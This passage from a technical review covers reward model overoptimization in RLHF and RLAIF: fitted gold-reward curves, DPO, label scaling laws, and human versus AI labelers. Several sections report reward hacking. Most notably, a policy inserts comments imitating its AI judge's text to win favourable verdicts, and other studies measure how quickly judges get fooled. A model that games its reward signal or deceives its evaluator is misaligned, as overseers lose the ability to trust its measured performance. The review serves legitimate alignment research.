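Second, they recalibrated the proxies. The training labels don't include the gold model's confidence, so a pair that it scores 0.01 apart gets the same label as a pair that it scores 3 apart. A proxy trained on such labels can't learn the right spread of scores, and if it ranks every pair correctly, it can always lower its loss by stretching its scores further. Gao and colleagues therefore multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that made its predictions best fit a validation set with soft labels, which record the gold model's confidence. For example, a gap of 0.5 between two gold scores gives a soft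 label of 62% under the Bradley-Terry formula. After this rescaling, a gap between proxy and gold reward means roughly the same thing for every proxy.

The rescaling took place after the experiments. It can't change which response best-of-n picks, and it probably makes little difference to PPO, whose optimizer adapts to the scale of the loss.

### Two equations and their peaks

Write d for √KL. Gao and colleagues found that one equation describes the gold reward under best-of-n and a slightly different one describes it under reinforcement learning:

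best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each optimizer has its own fitted α and β, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Under best-of-n, α is the initial slope of the gold reward curve. Under reinforcement learning, α is the gold reward at 1 nat, since log 1 is zero. In both equations, β bends the curve down. The coefficients change smoothly as the proxy reward model grows.

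The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/2β

and substituting this back gives a height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

log d = α/β − 1

At that point α − β log d equals β, so the height is β times d.

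| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| d where gold reward is back to zero | α/β | e^(α/β) |

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. That is a KL of 6.25 nats, or about the best of 1,400 responses, and gold reward is back to zero at 25 nats. Under reinforcement learning, with α = 1 and β = 0.4 (also invented), gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, a KL of 20 nats, and returns to zero at 148 nats.

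Whatever the coefficients are, the policy loses its whole gain in gold reward at four times the KL of the peak under best-of-n, and at e² times (about 7.4) under reinforcement learning.

The peak is also much harder to locate under reinforcement learning, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β by a quarter in both examples moves the best-of-n peak from 6.25 to 11 nats and the reinforcement learning peak from 20 to 106. A modest error in a fitted coefficient can therefore shift the predicted peak severalfold, so comparisons of two labelers by where their reinforcement learning curves peak should use observed peaks.

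### How well the equations predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n equation after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the equation accurately predicted the new gold scores. This is stronger evidence than there is for most fitted curves, although it extends the data by only about 30% in terms of d. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the early part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest. This test is weaker because they had already seen the later data when they chose the equation.

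The reinforcement learning equation also can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that if the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy at a divergence of KL can gain more than σ√(2·KL). With σ equal to 1, the invented reinforcement learning curve above breaks this limit below about 0.13 nats. Gao and colleagues knew about the problem. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope but extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried power laws, which need a third coefficient and ended up approximating the logarithm. They had no theory that singled out either equation.

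They also found no satisfactory equation for the proxy reward. Under best-of-n, it looks linear in d but curves slightly, enough that a straight line fits it poorly.

Both equations have exactly one peak. Khalaf and colleagues present a similar theorem for best-of-n, in which the gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Their only stated assumption about the gold reward is that it is bounded, which can't be enough. If most responses in the proxy's top half are good, those in the top 1% are bad, and those in the top 0.001% are excellent, the gold reward rises, falls and then rises again as n grows. Experimenters have found the single peak in real reward models, but a different reward model could break the pattern.

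### Reinforcement learning uses more KL

Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward by a given amount and to push it past its peak. OpenAI reported in 2022 that in summarization and similar tasks, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline.

Best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from the reference policy, and its average proxy score is close to the highest possible for its KL. If proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 1,000 responses scores 3.24 on average, while the highest average any policy could reach at the same KL is 3.44. In PPO, each step changes a policy that earlier steps have changed, and without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of this change in the policy apparently raises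 neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two optimizers looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy reward early on to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. So the gold reward at a given proxy reward depends mostly on the reward model and somewhat on the optimizer.

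### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of various strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but the gold reward at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty. In the comments on their LessWrong post about the paper, they explain that an unpenalized run can reach any point a penalized run can if it is stopped early.

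At equal KL, penalized policies had higher proxy rewards than unpenalized ones but no more gold reward. One commenter found this shocking because it implies that the two kinds of training produce different policies that happen to get similar gold rewards. The researchers had no firm explanation, but guessed that runs with a strong penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that the extra steps have some odd effect.

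They trust this result less than their others. It recurred in other environments, but they also had some evidence that it disappears under different training settings. PPO is a further complication because it already limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

If the result holds, the penalty affects comparisons between labelers. It changes the gap between proxy and gold reward at a given KL, so two runs with different penalties can show different gaps even if their reward models are equally good.

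### Overoptimization without label noise

The gold model supplied every label in these experiments, and its labels were more consistent than any that people or prompted language models produce. It always gives the same response the same score, has no bias towards whichever response comes first, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Gao and colleagues tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier, so they went back to fixed labels.

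The gold curves still peaked and fell, so overoptimization doesn't require label noise. A developer who replaces inconsistent people with a perfectly consistent AI should still expect it. A small reward model trained on 90,000 comparisons doesn't learn everything the gold model rewards, and a policy can exploit the difference.

The experiments can't show labeler error, because the same reward model labeled the training data and judged the results. This is a large omission. In their LessWrong post, Gao and colleagues write that the mismatch between labels and human intent "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of choosing the right training objective.

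An example from the paper's appendix shows both errors. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a proxy with 12 million parameters, is "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is an answer about a tornado. The proxy scores it much higher than the sponge, but its gold score is −0.34, so it correctly lowers the gold curve. The best of 30,000 is an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The gold model scores it 0.55, higher than the correct answer, so the plot counts it as an improvement, though most people would presumably disagree.

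The design may also make the gold model too easy for the proxy to imitate. Gao and colleagues warn that results with a synthetic gold model might not transfer to real settings, for instance because reward models correlate with one another. Their proxies and gold model all had the GPT-3 architecture, and a small GPT-3 model may find it easier to imitate a large one than to imitate people. Any reward model that learns from an AI labeler of its own family could have the same advantage. AI labels would then reduce reward-model error without changing labeler error.

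### Methods with no separate reward model

Many developers now train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model in between. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from the exponential tilt, the ideal policy for a given reward and KL penalty. Solving the tilt for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

where β is once again the penalty coefficient. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

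loss = − average of log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

The policy is its own reward model, so minimizing the DPO loss trains both at once. Since DPO doesn't use a separate proxy to score the policy's new responses, one might hope that it avoids overoptimization.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent overoptimization. They tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries from the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven values of β. Their gold reward was the win rate, or how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's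 summary to the human-written one across 256 prompts.

With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell, although the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. When β was small enough to let the policy move far from its starting point, the win rate often peaked a quarter of the way through the data, then fell as the KL kept growing. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points, so a single dip could be noise. But the pattern recurred across methods, and Rafailov and colleagues saw it again with a Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

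They then fitted Gao's reinforcement learning equation to the win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d (√KL), which is essentially Gao's equation for best-of-n. The data show a hump in √KL but can't distinguish the two formulas.

Rafailov and colleagues explain this by noting that preference pairs cover a tiny part of all possible responses, and the loss leaves the rest almost unconstrained. In their smallest example there are three possible responses. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third with anything. The DPO loss is at its minimum when the policy splits its probability evenly between the first two, but it is equally low when the policy puts nearly all its probability on the third.

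In this experiment, people supplied the labels and an AI supplied the gold reward, the reverse of Gao's setup. The decline could therefore partly reflect labeler error and disagreement between GPT-4 and the labelers. Length is another obvious possible cause, since DPO is known to exploit it. But when Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction, the policy still overoptimized, possibly more than without it.

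### Newer models

Researchers have found the same rise and fall in gold reward with newer models, but they have not tested the equations again as cleanly as in the test at n = 60,000. The design is still in use. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) relabels a preference dataset with a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model and trains 8-billion-parameter proxies on the new labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* uses a far smaller policy, with 410 million parameters, but repeats most of its runs with eight random seeds instead of the usual three.

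*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* comes closest to a modern repetition of the best-of-n experiment. It has a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs, trains Qwen3 proxies on them, and samples up to 8,192 responses for each test prompt, which takes best-of-n to 8 nats. It analyzes only the height of each proxy's peak and doesn't fit Gao's equation to the whole curve. In one condition, it draws labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, which reverses about a third of them. Peak height still depended on the amount of data in the same general way, though the fit was a little looser.

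*RePO* (2025) applies the reinforcement learning equation to another method that trains directly on preferences, with GPT-4 win rates as the gold reward. It replaces √KL with the average margin between chosen and rejected responses, so even a good fit wouldn't confirm anything about KL.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization used synthetic gold models, because the policy has to be evaluated throughout training. It adds an experiment in which GPT-4o compares checkpoints, so the judge is separate from the labeler but is still a model rather than a person.

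Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report the most detailed recent experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as the preferences. This model, which agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, served as the gold judge. They then trained smaller AI judges to imitate its verdicts and used these smaller judges to train story-writing policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs for the judge to compare. To track quality, they had both the gold judge and the smaller judge compare stories from different stages of training, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

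In one run, with a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the training judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These ratings imply that the training judge would prefer a story from step 460 to one from step 320 about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would prefer the earlier story about 85% of the time. The gold rating fluctuates, and it fell from 577 to 501 in the last ten steps alone, but the whole decline is about four times as large as that drop.

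The judge in that run wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Raychev and colleagues compared such judges with ones that answer immediately. On held-out pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But the policies trained by the immediate judges reached a higher gold peak in seven of eight matched settings, and they lost an average of 60 points from peak to finish, compared with 130 for the policies trained by the reasoning judges. So agreeing with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of pairs didn't make a judge safer to optimize against. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the reasoning judges, because they were trained differently and the gold judge itself answers immediately.

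When Raychev and colleagues weakened the regularization penalty by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. This fits the view of the penalty as a form of early stopping, since a strong penalty may keep a policy so close to its starting point that it never reaches its peak. They also fitted curves against KL but do not use them as quantitative evidence, because the original analysis smoothed the KL values before saving them and some of the saved values are negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence.

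## How the sizes of models and datasets change the curves

In the fitted equations from the last section, a larger model or dataset changes the values of α and β. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model, the number of comparisons and the size of the policy, but they always used the gold model, with 6 billion parameters, as the labeler. Developers who use AI labels can also choose the labeler, so they have to decide whether to spend their money on a better one or on more labels.

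### Larger reward models

When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the reward model, β fell smoothly as the model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. α also changed smoothly under best-of-n, but it barely changed under reinforcement learning, where one value worked for every reward model.

Since α is the gold reward at 1 nat under reinforcement learning, a constant α means that the smallest and largest reward models do about equally well at that distance. Their results differ more at larger distances. In the invented example from the last section, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak gold reward from 1.79 to 3.09, but raises the gold reward at 2 nats by only 4%. An experiment that stops early could therefore miss nearly all of the benefit of a better reward model, and presumably of better labels.

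Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, so they interpret its decrease as a gain in robustness. The trend does not extend to very small reward models. Two with fewer than 3 million parameters did little better than guessing and did not fit the curve, so the researchers excluded them.

The gold model also provides the labels, so the result shows only that larger reward models imitate their labeler better, and they should also imitate its biases better. The benefit of size could be smaller under human ratings than these curves suggest.

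### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Beyond that threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Larger reward models generally improved faster past the threshold, but they didn't need much less data to reach it. The researchers note that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their setup.

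They also checked whether the small datasets gave the reward models too few training steps. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as those four passes, gave 0.655. So adding new comparisons lowered the loss much more than repeating old ones.

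Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. Held-out loss can't be used this way to compare human and AI labels, because it also depends on how consistent the labeler is. If a labeler prefers A to B 73% of the time, a perfect model of that labeler has a loss of 0.58 on that pair. If the labeler prefers A 95% of the time, the loss is 0.20, but the more consistent labeler may be no more correct.

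### A law for the number of labels

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, offers one for the gold reward that a policy can gain:

gain grows in proportion to √min{log M, K}

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

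The law comes from a simplified model with a fixed set of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is admissible. A labeler compares M pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The reference policy also chooses without this knowledge, so it earns the average reward. The question is how much more a policy can earn after seeing the labels.

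The limit from the KL budget follows from the identity behind the exponential tilt: for any t above zero, t times a policy's average reward, minus its KL divergence, can't exceed log Z, where Z is again the average of e^(t·reward) under the reference policy. Measure rewards from their mean. A blindly chosen response has a normally distributed reward, so log Z is t²σ²/2, and

t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

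gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so we can pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(2K)/2, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The limit from the dataset has a similar proof. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't beat the best admissible response among those that the labeler compared, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. Let G be the amount by which the best one exceeds the mean, or zero if none does. Then e^(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t·reward) over these responses, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). The average of tG can't exceed the logarithm of the average of e^(tG), so

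t · gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t gives

gain ≤ σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM))

Both limits apply at once, which is why the law has a minimum. They hold for noisy and clean labels.

A policy can get close to these limits. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy then draws about e^K of the admissible responses at random and chooses the one that ranks highest, which uses at most K nats. Its gain has the same form as the upper limit, except that √(2M) replaces 2M inside the logarithm. For large budgets this roughly halves the logarithm, so the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. If the labels are noisy, responses can be ranked by their share of wins, since each takes part in many comparisons and random mistakes average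 out.

The model's weak point is its assumption that rewards are independent. A label on one answer gives no information about a similar answer, whereas a real reward model is useful only because it generalizes to answers that nobody has compared. The fraction p loosely represents this generalization. The theorem also predicts a plateau in gold reward where real curves fall, because it assumes a policy that makes the best possible use of the labels. Once that policy has used all the information in the labels, more KL neither helps nor hurts. The law can therefore predict the height of a peak, but not how steeply the gold reward falls afterward.

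The experiment tests how the highest gold reward that optimization reaches depends on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it trains on. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote responses to 1,000 prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled 300 pairs of responses to each prompt. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Gold reward was averaged over 128 new prompts, and the highest average was recorded for each proxy.

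With clean labels, the curve a + b·√log M fits the peaks closely at all three sizes, under both best-of-n and the exponential tilt. Its R² (the share of variation it accounts for) is between 0.970 and 0.992, compared with 0.947 to 0.963 for noisy labels. The noisy runs leave out the largest proxy. The range of 97% to 99% in the abstract covers only the clean labels.

The data clearly rule out faster growth. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in √M has an R² of 0.803 and a straight line in M has 0.571. But log M and √log M fit almost equally well there, with R² values of 0.990 and 0.992, and log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better when the labels are noisy. Statistical tests favor √log M for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The choice makes little practical difference, because every tenfold increase in labels adds the same amount to the peak under log M, and about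 a tenth less than the one before under √log M.

One smooth curve fits the results down to 600 comparisons, so there is no obvious sign of Gao's threshold at 2,000. Perhaps newer pretrained models need fewer examples to start learning.

### What ten times more labels buys

The main advantage of AI labels is their price. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that having GPT-4 compare two summaries cost $0.06, including the second query with the order reversed, against $0.67 for a human annotator. At those prices, the budget for 30,000 human labels pays for about 335,000 AI labels. If the peak is proportional to √log M, the return on the extra labels looks like this:

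| Comparisons | log M | √log M | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.01 | 2.83 | |
| 30,000 | 10.31 | 3.21 | 13% |
| 300,000 | 12.61 | 3.55 | 11% |
| 3,000,000 | 14.91 | 3.86 | 9% |

Using ten times as many labels raises the peak by about a tenth. It also raises log M by 2.3, which justifies up to 2.3 nats more optimization. For best-of-n, that means ten times as many samples. A developer who buys more labels without optimizing further may see little benefit.

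With eleven times as many labels, AI feedback therefore comes out ahead unless something about the labels lowers the peak by more than roughly 10%. If AI labels cost a hundredth as much as human ones, that threshold is still only 17%. These figures are sensitive to p. If only one compared response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, the upper limit on the gain rises by 26% with eleven times the labels, and the threshold becomes 21%. The fitted curves don't settle which threshold is right, because they have a free intercept and so don't require the peak to be proportional to √log M.

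The experiment also added labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so its datasets range from two prompts to 1,000. Collecting ten times as many labels for the same prompts may well help less than adding new prompts did.

Extra labels can't remove label bias, because the reward model learns a recurring error the same way it learns any other preference. If an AI labeler in the toy model from the theory section always judges by q + 2L, a reward model trained on enough of its labels will learn exactly that rule. Gold reward then peaks at 2.25, compared with 4 for an accurate proxy, and adding more labels doesn't raise the peak.

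A reward model trained on too little data can underrate quality because length is easier to learn. More labels help with this related problem because it is a failure to imitate the labeler. But the √log M law describes only this kind of improvement, since the 70-billion-parameter model that labeled the data also graded the results. If AI labels are biased, the law gives the height of the curve that the AI would measure, and people might measure a lower one.

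### Larger labelers

A developer who wants to reduce the bias needs a better labeler. Lee and colleagues had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 compare pairs of Reddit summaries, and checked the verdicts against human picks:

| Labeler | Agreement with people | Picked the same position after the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |

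Random guessing would score 50%, so the smallest model's labels are poor. When the two summaries were swapped, the model chose the same position more than half the time, and in 99% of those cases it chose the second. Averaging over both orders turns a fixed preference for one position into a label near 50–50, which carries little information but doesn't mislead the reward model.

This may be why a reward model trained on the smallest labeler's output agreed with people on 66.4% of held-out pairs, more than the labeler's own 62.7%. A reward model trained on the largest labeler's output agreed on 74.2%, less than the labeler's 78.0%. The two reward models were therefore about 8 points apart, compared with about 15 for the labelers. The comparison between labelers and reward models is loose because Lee and colleagues tested the labelers only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident.

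These percentages measure how often the labeler disagrees with human annotators, which only approximates its error because the annotators also make mistakes. On the dataset that supplied the summaries, people agree with one another only 73–77% of the time. The percentages don't determine a gold curve, because Lee and colleagues measured them on a fixed set of ordinary summaries before any policy had been optimized. The curve depends on the unusual summaries that optimization finds. The percentages also don't separate noise from bias, which can produce very different curves at the same level of agreement.

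So it's reasonable to expect a larger labeler to give a higher peak, but the table doesn't show how much higher or at what KL. In canonical RLAIF, a larger labeler is a one-time expense because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it labels the dataset once and isn't used during the reinforcement learning.

### Policies stronger than their labeler

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit a reward model's mistakes sooner than a smaller one, though they had expected it to. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. After the same number of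 training steps, the larger policy had moved less far from its starting point, as measured by KL.

Their tentative explanation is that this kind of training reweights what the reference policy already produces, so a larger model mainly provides a better starting point. But they tried only two sizes and say they may have missed a trend.

The 6-billion-parameter policy was 500 times the size of the smaller reward model, so a policy can be much larger than its reward model without overoptimizing sooner than a smaller policy would. However, the policy was no larger than the labeler, and Gao's plots can't show flaws that the labeler doesn't detect.

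Lee and colleagues tested a labeler the same size as the policy, using PaLM 2 XS for both. Human raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to those of the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when PaLM 2 L supplied the labels. The difference isn't statistically significant, and after a correction for length both figures are 59%. The PaLM 2 XS labeler agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, but training on its labels still improved the policy. These results are for selected checkpoints, however, and the policy might have deteriorated later in training.

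In canonical RLAIF, the labeler judges only responses written before optimization, so the policy is never optimized directly against the labeler. More recent experiments put an AI judge inside the training loop. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge evaluated each solution eight times without seeing the correct answer, and the proxy reward was the share of favorable verdicts. The gold reward was whether the final answer was correct.

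On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, peaking at 72.6%. So a judge can train a policy to outperform the judge itself, at least for a while. After the peak, the policy's accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. A run rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at how the policy was winning and found that it had started to insert comments into its solutions that were made to look like the judge's. By 30% through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. This looks a lot like adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to show.

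When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it sooner. How soon this happens may depend on the gap between policy and judge, in which case every new generation of policies will need a better judge. Or it may depend on the judge alone, in which case a weak judge would fail about as fast against any policy. Kenton and colleagues used a single starting policy, so their results fit both explanations.

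To separate the two, Wang (2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against several judges on school mathematics problems. Wang tracked the share of each policy's wrong answers that the judge accepted, rescaled so that 0 is the share at the start and 1 means the judge accepts all of them.

The most informative comparison is between the small policy paired with a 3-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy paired with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge has the bigger advantage over its policy, in both parameter count and measured skill. If that gap determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long as the larger one, but it reached the halfway mark 3.5 times sooner. It also reached 0.3 on the scale at a distance of 5–7 nats, compared with 14–16 nats for the larger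 judge. Across all twelve pairings, how far the judge was eventually fooled correlated with its initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (−0.69), and less clearly with the gap (−0.30). With only twelve pairings, Wang couldn't formally rule out the gap as the better predictor.

Policy size alone had a mixed effect. Against the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached the halfway mark in about half as many steps, but both policies reached 0.3 at about the same time and KL. Against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy was slower to reach 0.3. This broadly agrees with what Gao and colleagues found.

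This test differs somewhat, however. Accuracy on new problems never rose detectably under the judges' rewards, so there was no peak to locate. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, with 0.6 billion parameters against 1.5 billion. It failed no sooner than a judge the same size as the policy, but it was only slightly weaker than the policy, solving 58.5% of the problems to the policy's 61%.

Raychev and colleagues covered a wider range, training story-writing policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against judges with 4 billion. Policy size did matter with one kind of judge, the kind that reasoned before choosing. With these judges, the two smallest policies were still near their best gold ratings when the run ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The largest policy still had the highest peak,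 so a developer who stopped training in time would prefer it.

When the judge answered immediately, the early peak disappeared, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450. The choice of judge mattered more for larger policies. The reasoning judge raised the smallest policy's peak by 35 Elo points, which is within the margin of error. It lowered the largest policy's peak by 302 points, enough for the gold judge to prefer stories from the policy trained with the immediate judge about 85% of the time.

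This is the best evidence that a stronger policy can stop benefiting from an AI judge sooner, but it comes from one run per setting, and its horizontal axis is training steps. The saved KL values are too unreliable to show whether the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at a smaller distance from its starting point or reached the same distance in fewer steps. Gao's two policies peaked at the same distance, so the two results may not conflict.

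## The same training with human labels and with AI labels

The experiments in the last two sections used a model for the labels, the gold reward or both, and none compared the curves from human labels with those from AI labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that replaces crowdworkers with language models so that researchers can test training methods cheaply. They wanted to know whether simulated training goes wrong in the same way as training on human labels. The policy's win rate rose and then fell with human labels, but kept rising with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt.

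This is weaker evidence than it looks that AI labels cause less overoptimization, because GPT-4 judged the policies trained on its own labels. When people judged policies of both kinds, the one trained on human labels did better.

### One starting model, several labelers

Every run started from the same policy, LLaMA 7B (an open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta) fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. The policy generated pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and both people and AI annotators compared the two responses in each pair.

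The human labelers were 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Dubois and colleagues picked them from 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. The researchers later dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, as someone clicking at random would. But dropping workers for this reason also makes the remaining human labels slightly more similar to GPT-4's.

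The simplest AI labeler was one GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0, which removes randomness from the model's output. Dubois and colleagues also built a pool of 13 annotators: five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. For training in the simulator, they used this pool but flipped 25% of its labels at random.

They added the flips because the AI annotators were more consistent than people. To measure consistency, they checked how often one label for a pair disagreed with the majority of three other labels from the same source, and called the result the annotator's variance:

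| Source of labels | Variance | Best-of-n win rate as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Rises, then falls |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | Keeps rising |
| 13 AI annotators | 0.26 | Keeps rising |
| 13 AI annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Rises, then falls |

GPT-4 was no better than a crowdworker at predicting what people would pick. It matched the majority vote of three people about 65% of the time, and a fourth person did so 66% of the time. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers therefore differed much more in consistency than in agreement with people.

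*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) found a similar gap in consistency when people and language models rated conference papers. A GPT model's ratings had about a quarter as much noise as the human ratings. But a Llama model's ratings were about as noisy as the human ones, so low noise seems to depend on which model does the labeling.

### Where the curves turned down

Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on the responses that best-of-n selects. They measured how often a judge preferred the policy's responses to Davinci003's on 805 instructions, and plotted this win rate against the average proxy reward.

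With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell under both PPO and best-of-n, while expert iteration leveled off. The flipped labels from the AI pool produced the same pattern. With plain GPT-4 labels, all three methods kept improving as optimization continued, and best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO, although PPO did better with human labels. A developer who relied on the GPT-4 simulation would have picked the wrong method and optimized for too long.

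The paper says GPT-4 feedback shows no overoptimization. In slides for a talk later that year, Dubois and colleagues wrote, slightly more cautiously, that it "doesn't lead to much over-optimization".

The human curves have few points because each policy cost $242 to evaluate. They cover PPO at 40, 80 and 200 steps and best-of-n at 4, 16 and 128 samples, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The paper reports a human win rate for best-of-n of 51% at n = 16 in one table and 50.7% at n = 1,024 in another. Its other results for human labels stop at n = 128, so 1,024 is probably a mistake. If it is correct, the best-of-n win rate hardly declined between n = 16 and n = 1,024.

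Still, independent evidence supports a decline with human labels. Stiennon and colleagues used people both to label and to rate summaries, and found that with enough optimization their reward model became anti-correlated with human preferences, meaning that people tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower.

The horizontal axis is a bigger problem, because a more consistent labeler spreads the proxy scores further apart. If we assume for simplicity that every pair is equally hard, a variance of 0.35 means that each person picks the more popular response about 73% of the time, and GPT-4's 0.10 corresponds to about 92%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels would place the two responses nearly two and a half times as far apart as one trained on human labels. A given proxy reward would then reflect less optimization in the GPT-4 plot than in the human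 one.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence can be calculated from n alone. With human labels, the win rate peaked at an n of around 16, or 1.8 nats. With GPT-4 labels, it was still rising at 1,024, or 5.9 nats. So if each labeler judges the policies trained on its own labels, the peak comes at a smaller KL divergence with human labels.

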